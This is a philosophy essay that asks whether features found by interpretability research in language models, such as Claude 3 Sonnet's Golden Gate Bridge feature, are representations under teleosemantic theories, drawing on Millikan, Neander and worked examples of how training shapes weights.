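# Whether trained neural network features are representations according to teleosemantics

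## Mental representation and neural network features

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain how an inner state can be about something else. According to these theories, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Those functions usually come from natural selection or learning. Philosophers developed the theories with frogs, bees and people in mind, but artificial neural networks raise the same problem, because researchers who study their internals regularly report that part of a network represents something in the world.

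The best-known report of this kind is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which described millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting how it continues) that Anthropic released in March 2024. The researchers labelled feature 31,164,353 "Golden Gate Bridge". It responded most strongly to passages about the bridge, but also to pictures of the bridge and to the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. When the researchers forced the feature's activity to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

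The label summarises these results well, but whether it is true depends on what determines a state's content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of content, information and use. On the first, a state represents what it correlates with, so the relevant evidence is about its causes. On the second, a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards, so the relevant evidence is about its effects. The evidence about the bridge is of both kinds. But few philosophers now expect either idea alone to give a complete theory, and neither, as it stands, takes into account what the state is for.

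### Status, content and vehicle

Anyone who defends the label has to show first that the item represents something, rather than merely being active at certain times, and second that it represents the bridge, rather than suspension bridges in general, San Francisco landmarks, or the words "Golden Gate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the first the question of representational status and the second the question of content, and adds that philosophers have tended to concentrate on content.

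Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a piece of Python code. It was also active on the same typo in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence. It was active on division by zero too, which involves no misspelling. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, not just typos. They reasoned carefully about what the feature represents while assuming that it represents something.

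Chalmers gives a case where that assumption looks doubtful. One feature in Claude is active when the model flatters its user, and the researchers named it after sycophancy. Yet a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery. The feature may help cause the model's flattery, as a short temper helps cause shouting, without having any content about flattery.

A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. For example, the printed word "bridge" is a vehicle, and the structure it stands for is its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a neuron or a pattern of activity and sometimes meaning a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Keeping "feature" for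 the internal item is simplest, because it leaves open whether the item has any content.

### Why correlation is not enough

The obvious theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. In the version philosophers call the crude causal theory, a state represents that a horse is present if and only if its cause is always a horse.

Smoke in a forest means fire, and rings in a stump mean years of growth. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that it cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Thoughts and sentences, however, can have a meaning and still be wrong. Many philosophers regard this capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representing anything.

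The crude theory, which derives content from causes, leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose that horses put a person into a state, S, which leads the person to think "horse", and that one dark night a cow puts the person into S. We would naturally say that S means horse and that the person has made a mistake. But on the crude theory, S must mean something like "horse or cow on a dark night", because cows on dark nights are now among its causes. The cow fits that description, so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake, because anything that wrongly causes S becomes part of its content. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave the difficulty its best-known form, and philosophers now call it the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or".

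One repair is to count only the causes of S that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a short distance, which excludes cows. But in daylight the image of the horse on the retina also causes S, and the repair gives no reason to think S means the horse (the distal cause) rather than the image (the proximal cause, which is nearer to S in the causal chain). Even if only horses counted, S might still mean "horse in daylight". If S does mean "horse" by day, we still need a reason to think it also means "horse" after dark.

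The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same problem. At lower levels of activity, it also responds to other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible explanations: the level of activity may track the model's confidence that the bridge is under discussion, the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, their method may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly off. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues further that the label is doubtful. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well passages fit the label, and by those scores the typical passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The feature's weak responses are errors or noise if its content is the bridge, but many of them are correct if its content is something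 looser. Collecting more data on what activates the feature cannot settle which content it has, because the data would be the same either way.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to a more ambitious claim by Huh and colleagues, that large models with different designs and training data develop similar internal geometries because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Landau and Keren answer that a similarity between two models' activity does not determine what either model represents. Two models can share a geometry while responding to different properties of the input, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also observes. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations between a model's activity and any given property become more numerous as models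 grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

### Function and the possibility of error

A function sets a standard that the thing with the function can fail to meet. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a gland too damaged to secrete any still has that function. Most teleosemantic theorists say this is because earlier glands secreted melatonin and selection preserved glands of that kind for doing so. The standard is a historical fact and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

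Suppose that learning established state S because it guided the person's dealings with horses. Then S has a function involving horses, and a cow that triggers S one night does not change that function, just as one damaged gland does not change the function of pineal glands. Teleosemantics is meant to show that S therefore means "horse" rather than "horse or cow", and that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. A full theory must specify which system has the function and exactly what the function is, and the main authors disagree about this.

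Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or carrying reliable information about. For Ruth Millikan, content depends on the consumer, the mechanism that uses the state. The content is roughly the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led selection to keep it. David Papineau holds that a desire represents the effect it is supposed to produce, and a belief represents the condition under which acting on it will satisfy the desires that go with it. Karen Neander focuses on causes and holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from evolution, learning, or a contribution to survival. He also requires that a system achieve its results in varied circumstances, through inner components that correlate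 with the world or mirror its structure.

Millikan's and Neander's theories can assign different contents to the same state, as they do in the case of the frog. Frogs dart their tongues at small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible. On Millikan's theory, the state in the frog's visual system that triggers this has the content that there is frog food, because only food helped the ancestors of the tongue-darting mechanism do their job. On Neander's, the content is that there is something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye is sensitive to those properties. If the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that is inedible, the state is therefore in error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Both theories allow for error, but in different cases, and we should expect them to differ in the same way about the bridge item.

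### How a neural network works

A neural network performs many small, similar calculations in units called neurons, which designers arrange in layers. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero. If a neuron using this rule has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 + 1, so its activation is 2. The inputs 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 1, or −1, which the rule turns into 0. In ordinary use, a new input changes the activations but not the weights.

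A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Chalmers puts its size in Claude 3 Sonnet at somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token, though Anthropic has not published the figure. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

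The weights begin as random numbers, and training makes them useful. In the standard procedure, the model predicts each next token in a passage that people have written. Each prediction receives a penalty called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if "the Golden Gate" is followed by "Bridge" in the passage, the loss is about 0.7 when the model gave "Bridge" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01. The procedure then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then train the model further on dialogues so that it behaves as an assistant.

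No one programs a bridge detector into a model. If the trained model has one, it is because distinguishing bridge passages from other passages helped reduce the loss. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes features as being tested by the quality of the predictions they lead to. This looks much like a history of selection, which is why teleosemantics seems to apply to neural networks. An argument is still needed to establish whether the likeness is close enough to give features functions.

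Engineers describe deep networks as learning "representations" layer by layer. In a network that classifies images, early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. This use of the word can mislead. Williams and colleagues note that engineers often apply it to any intermediate pattern of activations, whether or not the pattern has a definite function of encoding something. In that sense every network has representations by definition, so the question of whether its features are representations does not arise.

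### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have looked for features in single neurons, in directions in activation space and in the latents of sparse autoencoders. Single neurons are the simplest candidates. Early work on image networks found neurons that seemed to respond to a colour or a vertical edge, which made it natural to hope that each neuron had one such role.

A direction is a pattern spread over many neurons. The activations of a thousand neurons define a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies how much each neuron contributes. The strength of a feature is how far the network's state lies along that feature's direction. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a notice for the general public, fairly describes the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a specific combination of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture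 that networks represent meaningful concepts as such directions.

A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. A network can fit in far more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. A space of several thousand dimensions has a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. On a smaller scale, three properties can fit into two dimensions if each is assigned one of three arrows drawn from a single point, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each property is how far the activity extends along its arrow. One unit of activity along the first arrow gives a reading of 1 for the first property and −0.5 for each of the others, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes these false readings. But when two of the properties occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition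 therefore suits properties that seldom coincide, and a property as specific as a mention of one bridge seldom coincides with most others.

If features overlap in this way, reading them off neuron by neuron will fail, and researchers need a tool to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network of two layers that they train on recorded activations of the network under study. Its first layer turns each list of activations, x, into a much longer list of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum,

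x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction in the original network's activation space. Training reduces the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The first part penalizes rebuilding the activations badly, the second penalizes using many items at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary is the long list of directions, and item 31,164,353 is one entry in it.

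Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Most items in the sample the researchers checked did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of them, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, though the critic on LessWrong replied that 0.3 is far more than chance would produce. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete, with items for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

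The sparse autoencoder is not part of Claude, and its units did nothing while Anthropic trained the model. So if anything here got a function from that training, it is the direction in Claude's activations that a dictionary item picks out. Which directions the dictionary picks out depends partly on the researchers' choices. The smallest dictionary has one item for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, a pattern known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. A teleosemanticist may find this harder to accept, since if a direction represents because of what training kept it for, there should be a fact about which directions training kept.

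### Representation without belief

The bridge feature could represent the bridge without Claude believing anything about the bridge, understanding what a bridge is or being conscious of one. Chalmers remarks that even thermostats clearly have goals and representations in some sense.

According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive behaviour that suits its content. Herrmann and Levinstein later set out four requirements for belief, which a state can satisfy to varying degrees. Templeton and colleagues found features related to consciousness and self-awareness that became active when a user asked Claude about itself, but they similarly warn that this does not show that Claude has either. Claude may, for example, use features related to emotion to tell a user that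 it has no emotions.

Teleosemantics suits the question of whether neural network features are representations, because its proponents never confined it to minds. One of Millikan's favourite examples is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The dance represents where the nectar is and can misrepresent the distance, and we can say this without attributing a belief to the dance.

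## Millikan's criterion for being a representation

On Ruth Millikan's theory, the honeybee's dance is a representation because of its role between two mechanisms that natural selection shaped to work together. One mechanism, in the dancing bee, produces the dance, and the other, in the bees that follow it, turns the dance into a flight. The flight reaches nectar only when the dance corresponds to the nectar's location. On this theory, any state that plays such a role is a representation, whatever it is made of.

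In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, Millikan (1984) built this account on a general theory of function that covers body organs, behaviour and customs as well as thoughts and sentences. She treats "representation", like "pump", as a word for things with a certain kind of function, so we need the theory to state the criterion exactly.

### Proper and derived functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, condenses a definition that fills two chapters of the book. Roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if either of these holds:

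1. A is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that performed F, partly because of the properties that A has inherited from them, and A exists because they performed it.
2. A is the product of a device that, in its circumstances, had F as a proper function, and that normally brings F about by producing something like A.

Under the first clause, circulating blood is a function of the heart, and secreting melatonin is a function of the pineal gland. Earlier hearts also thumped, but their thumping does not explain why hearts still exist, so thumping is not a function of the heart.

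Other philosophers define functions without appealing to history. Robert Cummins, for example, counts anything a part contributes to a capacity of the larger system as a function of that part. By that definition, making rain is arguably a function of clouds, because rain helps keep the soil moist. Millikan grants that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but denies that they are for producing rain.

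Because Millikan's proper functions depend on history, an exact double of a living person, formed by accident from scattered molecules, would have none. Its heart would pump, but pumping would not be its proper function, and its eyes would not be for seeing. Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan replies that she is identifying what underlies the cases we call functions, as chemists identified what underlies the cases we call acids, and not analysing the ordinary meaning of "function". Litmus paper might turn red in some odd case without acid, and that would not change what acidity is. Similarly, the double would show all the usual signs of purpose without having any. The reply works if functions have a hidden nature, as acids do. Someone who thinks a heart's function depends only on how it works now will not be persuaded.

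The second clause is needed because many representations have never occurred before. A bee may dance for a patch of flowers that no bee had visited before, at an angle and length that no bee has ever danced. Millikan uses the example of a chameleon to explain how something new can have a function. The mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the relational proper function of producing a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism acquires the adapted proper function of producing green. The green colouring then has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon from predators, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before.

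Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, gives an exact definition. A product d of a mechanism m has F₂ as a derived proper function if and only if:

- m has both F₁ and F₂ as proper functions;
- m performs F₂ by first performing F₁; and
- m produced d in something close to the way in which such mechanisms have performed F₁ in the past.

For the chameleon, F₁ is producing a matching colour and F₂ is concealment. The middle requirement limits which functions a product can inherit. Blood carries oxygen and hormones at the same time, but it does not carry one by means of carrying the other, so functions like these do not pass from a producer to its product.

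Justin Garson objects that derived functions are a patch, added to rescue cases that the core theory cannot handle. He also doubts that they help much, since evolution gave no mechanism the function of making us respond to microwave ovens, yet we can think about them. Roloff answers that relational functions are ordinary direct functions, and that once we accept them, derived functions follow without further assumptions. A mechanism that forms concepts may have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just encountered. When someone first hears of democracy, that mechanism acquires the function of producing a concept of democracy, and the concept acquires the function of collecting information about democracies. This answers the charge that derived functions are a patch, but it answers the objection about microwave ovens only if we have a concept-forming mechanism with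 so general a function, which Roloff considers plausible but does not try to establish.

However, a producer that has no functions cannot give its products derived functions. It is therefore a separate question whether anything in a neural network's training can supply the first function in the chain.

### Normal conditions

A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Those few successes are enough to explain why we still have the reflex.

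A Normal explanation is the main explanation of how items of a certain kind have performed their function in the past. Normal conditions are the conditions that such an explanation must include. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because these conditions need not be common. For example, the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm cell to perform its function, although very few sperm cells ever meet one.

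Normal explanations can be more or less detailed. According to Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the least detailed one for the heart mentions a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one adds where the impulses come from, and a complete one would include constant gravity. The theory of representation uses the least detailed explanation, which leaves out most of this background.

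### The four conditions

Millikan first called her theory biosemantics, and she worded its conditions somewhat differently in 1984, 1989 and 2021. The following four recur. A state is a representation if:

1. It Normally stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it, the consumer.
2. Selection, learning or design has fitted the two mechanisms to each other, so that the presence and proper working of each is a Normal condition for the other to perform its functions.
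3. When the state guides the consumer, the consumer performs its functions in the Normal way only if the state corresponds, by a certain rule, to some condition in the world.
4. The state belongs to a range of possible states, and the same rule pairs differences among these states with differences among the conditions.

The state represents the condition mentioned in the third requirement. That requirement's wording suits states that describe how things are. If a state instead directs, as a command does, the consumer's function is to bring about the condition that the rule pairs with the state.

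In 1984 Millikan called anything of this kind an "intentional icon". She reserved "representation" for icons whose consumer also has to identify what their parts stand for, and she did not count the bee's dance as one. Her later work uses "representation" for all intentional icons, and philosophers who discuss how easy her criterion is to meet usually have this later use in mind.

Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain the fourth requirement with the example of a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger. Other beavers hear the slap and flee. They could not flee without oxygen, so oxygen is a Normal condition of their success, just as danger is. The slap represents only the danger, because the slap's time and place vary with those of the danger and not with anything about oxygen.

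Nicholas Shea has objected that a one-to-one correspondence is too easy to find to explain anything by itself. For example, there are 40,320 ways to pair eight dances one-to-one with eight places. The rule that matters is the one that explains the consumers' past success, and the third requirement already picks that one out. So the fourth requirement helps determine what a state represents, but it does little to determine whether the state represents anything. Even a slap that differs from other slaps only in when and where it happens meets the fourth requirement.

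### The honeybee's dance

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a figure of eight on the vertical comb, waggling along the middle stretch. The angle between this stretch and the vertical matches the angle between the direction of the nectar and the direction of the sun. The waggling lasts roughly one second longer for each extra kilometre to the nectar. For example, waggling for a second and a half at 60 degrees to the right of vertical corresponds to nectar a kilometre and a half away, 60 degrees to the right of the sun.

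The bee dance meets the first condition because a mechanism in the dancing bee produces it and mechanisms in the other bees consume it, converting it into a direction of flight. It meets the second because neither the producer nor the consumers would have been any use without the other, and selection preserved them together.

The dance also meets the third condition. The consumers' job includes getting the bees to nectar, and they have done that job in the past because dances corresponded to the location of nectar by the rule just described. If the nectar is really 90 degrees to the right of the sun, the followers will arrive nearly 800 metres away from it, and the dance is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to States of Affairs* points out that such a dance is still supposed to correspond to a direction, because bees benefited from earlier dances. The dance meets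 the fourth condition because if it turns by 10 degrees, the place it represents moves by 10 degrees around the hive.

Roloff uses the same case to show how the dance gets its own functions. The dance-making mechanism has the functions of producing a dance that bears a certain relation to the nectar the bee has found, thereby making other bees fly to that nectar, and thereby bringing nectar in. When the nectar lies to the southeast, the mechanism acquires the adapted functions of producing one particular dance and making the other bees fly southeast. The dance inherits the mechanism's functions other than producing the dance itself, so it has the functions of making bees fly southeast and bringing in nectar, even if no bee has ever danced it before.

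### Describing and directing at once

The dance represents where the nectar is, but it also sends the bees there. Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She explains the two sides with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If a shopping list does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag, but if an inventory does not match, the mistake is in the list.

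The list is directive when it is used for shopping. A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding its users to produce the condition that would satisfy it. A representation is descriptive when its users can perform their functions as designed only if its truth condition holds. For instance, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet will help me stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

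A hen's food call both directs and describes. Its function is to make the chicks come and eat, so its directive content is that they should come and eat the food. It works only when there is food, so it also has the descriptive content that there is food here now.

Millikan insists that the call is not just a description and a directive added together. To use separate representations of facts and goals, an animal must combine them by inference. The call leads a chick straight to action, without the chick having to infer what to do from a belief that there is food and a desire to eat. Millikan therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu representations. She also thinks that people still have some of the older kind, including intentions, which both direct an action and describe the future for use in making other plans.

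Artiga argues that if the simplest representations are of this kind, then all representations must be. The argument can be put in five steps:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer that have the functions the theory requires.
2. The producer helps the consumer by making the representation, so the representation is always supposed to get the consumer to bring about some effect, E.
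3. The least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer does this always mentions some condition, S, and the representation describes S.
4. A representation directs whatever effect it is supposed to get its consumer to bring about.
5. So, necessarily, every representation describes some S and directs some E.

If Artiga is right, pure descriptions, such as beliefs, and pure directives, such as desires, cannot have developed. This would be awkward for Millikan, because one attraction of her proposal is that it could explain how they developed from something simpler.

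Millikan and David Papineau have suggested that a state loses its directive content when it is no longer tied to any particular behaviour. For example, a belief about an umbrella can lead to very different actions. Artiga replies that the state then loses its descriptive content too. On this theory, a state describes whatever its consumer needs to succeed, and a consumer with no definite task has no definite needs, so the state has nothing definite to describe.

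The weak point in the argument is the fourth step. On Millikan's definition, a directive must guide its users towards the condition that a rule pairs with it, and having an intended effect is not enough. My belief about the umbrella is supposed to have effects, but these vary with what I want. If I want to stay dry, I take the umbrella, and if I want to know whether Susan has returned it, I conclude that she has. No rule pairs the belief by itself with one outcome it is supposed to bring about. Millikan has also replied that Artiga misunderstands her position. In any case, the dispute is about what kind of content representations have, and both sides accept the same conditions for being a representation.

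### The Watt governor

A Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve that admits steam. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

In a simplified governor with very light arms hinged on the spindle, the vertical distance h from the hinge down to the balls depends only on how fast the spindle turns:

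h = g/ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 revolutions a minute h is about 25 centimetres, and at 66 it is about 20.5. So the balls rise by more than 4 centimetres when the speed increases by a tenth.

The spindle and its connection to the engine produce the height of the arms, and the linkage and valve use it. Engineers designed these parts to work together and kept copying the design because it kept engines steady, which gives the parts proper functions. The valve does its job in the Normal way only if the height of the arms corresponds to the speed of the engine. If rust holds the arms down while the engine races, the valve stays open when it should close, and the arms misrepresent the speed. The arms can take many heights, and the formula pairs each with a different speed. The arms therefore meet all four conditions,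 and they even seem to be a pushmi-pullyu representation, since each height also corresponds to a position the valve should take.

Millikan accepts this result. In 2021, following the philosopher William Bechtel, she wrote that the height of the arms in a working governor represents the pressure in the engine's cylinder. The engine's speed seems a better candidate, because the governor's job is to keep it steady, but the arms represent something on either view. She added that representations are only pieces or properties of things that a mechanism uses in a certain way. Many philosophers see the governor as a reason to require more than her four conditions.

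### Correlations that are not representations

Tree rings have natural meaning, but they do not represent the tree's age. The tree lays down wood to carry water and hold itself up, and no part of the tree has the function of using the number of rings. A forester may count the rings to tell the tree's age, but selection did not adapt trees and foresters to each other. The rings therefore fail the first two conditions. If the forester writes "84 years" in a notebook, the note does represent the tree's age, because people write and read such notes to keep track of trees' ages. In defending teleosemantics, Mann and Pain distinguish things that merely vary together in nature from things that correspond by a rule that depends on a function.

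A heartbeat that quickens with excitement is a closer case, because the heart has a proper function and other organs depend on what it does. Muscles need the oxygen in the blood that the heart delivers, but they would work just as well if the heart had sped up for some reason other than excitement. The explanation of how muscles do their job doesn't involve any correspondence between the pulse and excitement, so the heartbeat fails the third condition. The nerve signals that set the heart's pace plausibly do meet the criterion, because the heart's response to them is useful only if the body needs more blood.

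Suppose a group of brain cells is active whenever a horse is near, but no other part of the brain has ever used this activity. The activity fails the first condition because it has no consumer. A scientist who learned to detect horses by recording from the cells would not change this, for the same reason that the forester does not turn tree rings into representations.

Nothing uses a bee's dance in an empty hive either, but the dance still represents a place because there are mechanisms whose function is to use dances of that kind. The brain activity is not a representation because nothing has the function of using it.

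All three cases meet the fourth condition, because tree rings vary systematically with years, heart rate with excitement, and the unused activity with the presence of horses. But even a perfect correspondence would not make any of them a representation.

### Complexity, awareness and causation

Millikan does not require a representation to be complex. One of her examples is the 1775 signal to Paul Revere, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. For any given night, the system had two possible messages. A richer system can represent more, but if having the job of guiding a consumer makes something a representation, a simple state can be a representation just as a complex one can.

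The conditions don't require awareness, for a similar reason. The 1984 book argues that we can and should explain how thoughts are about things separately from explaining consciousness. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, agrees that conscious states represent, but denies that consciousness is what makes them represent. States that felt exactly the same could in principle have represented something else, or nothing. Nor does a consumer need awareness to "interpret" a state. Artiga defines an interpreter as a system that takes the state as input and has the function of producing some activity as a result. By this definition, the valve of a steam engine is an interpreter.

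The conditions also do not require that the thing represented cause the state, or that the state carry information about it. According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan's reason is that a thing's function is always an effect it is supposed to have, but carrying information depends on the state's origin and its current relation to the world. They describe someone who concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, when by chance he is. Dennett's presence did not cause the belief, and the belief carries no information about where he is, but it is true and will guide the person to him as well as a properly formed belief would. A belief about the future can be true without luck and still not be caused by what it represents, since tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's belief that it will rain.

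Neander disagrees about perceptual states, whose content she ties to their causes. Millikan also thinks that the way a state comes about matters. Any mechanism that produces representations of facts must have some method of detecting those facts, even an unreliable one. The third part of Roloff's definition also gives a new state a derived function only if its producer made it in something close to the Normal way. If a poisoned bee staggered on the comb and happened to trace the figure of a dance, its movements might have no derived function, even if the other bees followed them and found nectar.

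## Whether training gives internal states functions

A mechanism can pass functions on to its products only if it has functions of its own. In a neural network the weights produce the activations, so an argument that activations have functions has to start with the weights and the training that shaped them.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the case briefly. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, and arrangements of weights that reduce it tend to last, as traits that help an animal reproduce tend to last in a species. They conclude that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. With a step added to get from weights to activations, the argument is:

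1. If an item has persisted or spread because of an effect it had, it has the function of producing that effect.
2. Trained weights have persisted because of their effects on the loss.
3. So trained weights have functions.
4. Activations get functions from the weights that produce them.
5. So activations have functions too.

Some philosophers who explain functions by selection would not apply the opening premise to machines. As Rama notes in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024), Millikan wanted to extend selected-effect functions beyond living systems and Neander did not. But if an item has a function because its effects explain why it is there, it is hard to see why it must also be alive. The harder question is whether training keeps weights because of their effects, which we can check in a network small enough to work through by hand.

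### A classifier that relies on snow

Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell wolves from dogs. It has a unit, h, whose activation is 1 when a photograph contains snow and 0 when it does not. The classifier multiplies h by a weight, w, and gives "wolf" the probability

σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The model has no bias term, or added constant, so a photograph without snow always gets a probability of 0.5 and has no effect on w. The training set has 500 photographs of wolves, 475 with snow, and 500 of dogs, 25 with snow.

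With the usual loss, the gradient for a snowy photograph is σ(w) − 1 if it shows a wolf and σ(w) if it shows a dog. A negative gradient means that raising w would lower the loss. At w = 0.5 the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of about 0.62, so each snowy wolf contributes −0.38 and each snowy dog 0.62. The average over the 500 snowy photographs is

(475 × −0.38 + 25 × 0.62)/500 ≈ −0.33.

So w rises until the average gradient is zero, which happens when σ(w) = 475/500 = 0.95, or w = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. By then the average loss on snowy photographs has fallen from about 0.50 to about 0.20.

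Suppose the unit responds to a date stamp instead of snow, and the stamp appears on 250 photographs of each animal. The average gradient over the stamped photographs is σ(w) − 0.5. If w starts at 0, the average gradient is zero, so training on average moves w neither up nor down. If w starts at 0.5, the average gradient is about 0.12, and training lowers w to zero.

Training therefore connects the snow unit to the output and disconnects the date-stamp unit, because raising the probability of "wolf" usually lowers the loss when there is snow but makes no difference on average when there is a date stamp. This effect on the loss is part of the explanation of why w is 2.94, which is good evidence for the second premise, whatever the snow unit turns out to represent.

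### Variation, copying and competition

Natural selection acts on variation that arises without regard to its usefulness. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes how most of the randomness in training lies in the parameters' small initial values. The gradient then directs the changes. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference does not matter, because in both cases an optimising process establishes a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

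I think the difference goes further, because a selected effect is something an item has actually done, whereas a gradient measures what would happen if a weight were slightly different. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training as checking whether small changes "would have made the score lower or higher". Suppose w starts at exactly zero. The snow unit then has no influence on any output, but the average gradient over snowy photographs is −0.45, so w rises, and no past effect of the connection explains that increase.

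But the connection's effect on the output does explain the later updates. Once w is above zero, the connection raises the probability of "wolf" on real photographs, and training calculates each new gradient from outputs that the connection helped to produce. If the next thousand photographs had shown mostly dogs in the snow, w would have come down again. The weight stays near 2.94 because of the connection's history of effects during training, even though those effects don't explain the first update.

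A more serious difference is that training does not copy weights. Each weight stays in place while its value changes, but Millikan's main definition of a proper function applies to copies of earlier items. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that anyone who calls a process selection must say what reproduces in it. When a person considers two hypotheses and discards one, the other persists but does not reproduce.

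Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, reply that reproduction is unnecessary. On their broader account, a trait's function is the effect that helped it reproduce or persist better than others in a population in the past. Kingsbury thinks this counts too many effects as functions. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they are hard, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau answer that rocks do not form the right kind of population, because how fast one rock erodes does not affect the others. They add that selection in the central cases is cumulative, with later adaptations building on earlier ones, while the sorting of rocks is not.

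Weights differ from rocks in both respects. They compete, though only mildly. Suppose the classifier has two units that detect snow equally well, with weights w₁ and w₂. The output depends on the sum of the weights, so training stops when w₁ + w₂ reaches 2.94. If w₁ is already 2.94 and w₂ is zero, training doesn't push w₂ up or down on average, although it would have raised w₂ if w₁ had been lower. In a deep network, training is also cumulative, because the weights in each layer adapt to what the other layers have come to compute.

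The one-weight classifier has no such accumulation, but Garson and Papineau do not require it in every case. The wings of the peppered moth darkened in industrial Manchester through a simple change in frequency, and many people would say the dark wings have the function of camouflage.

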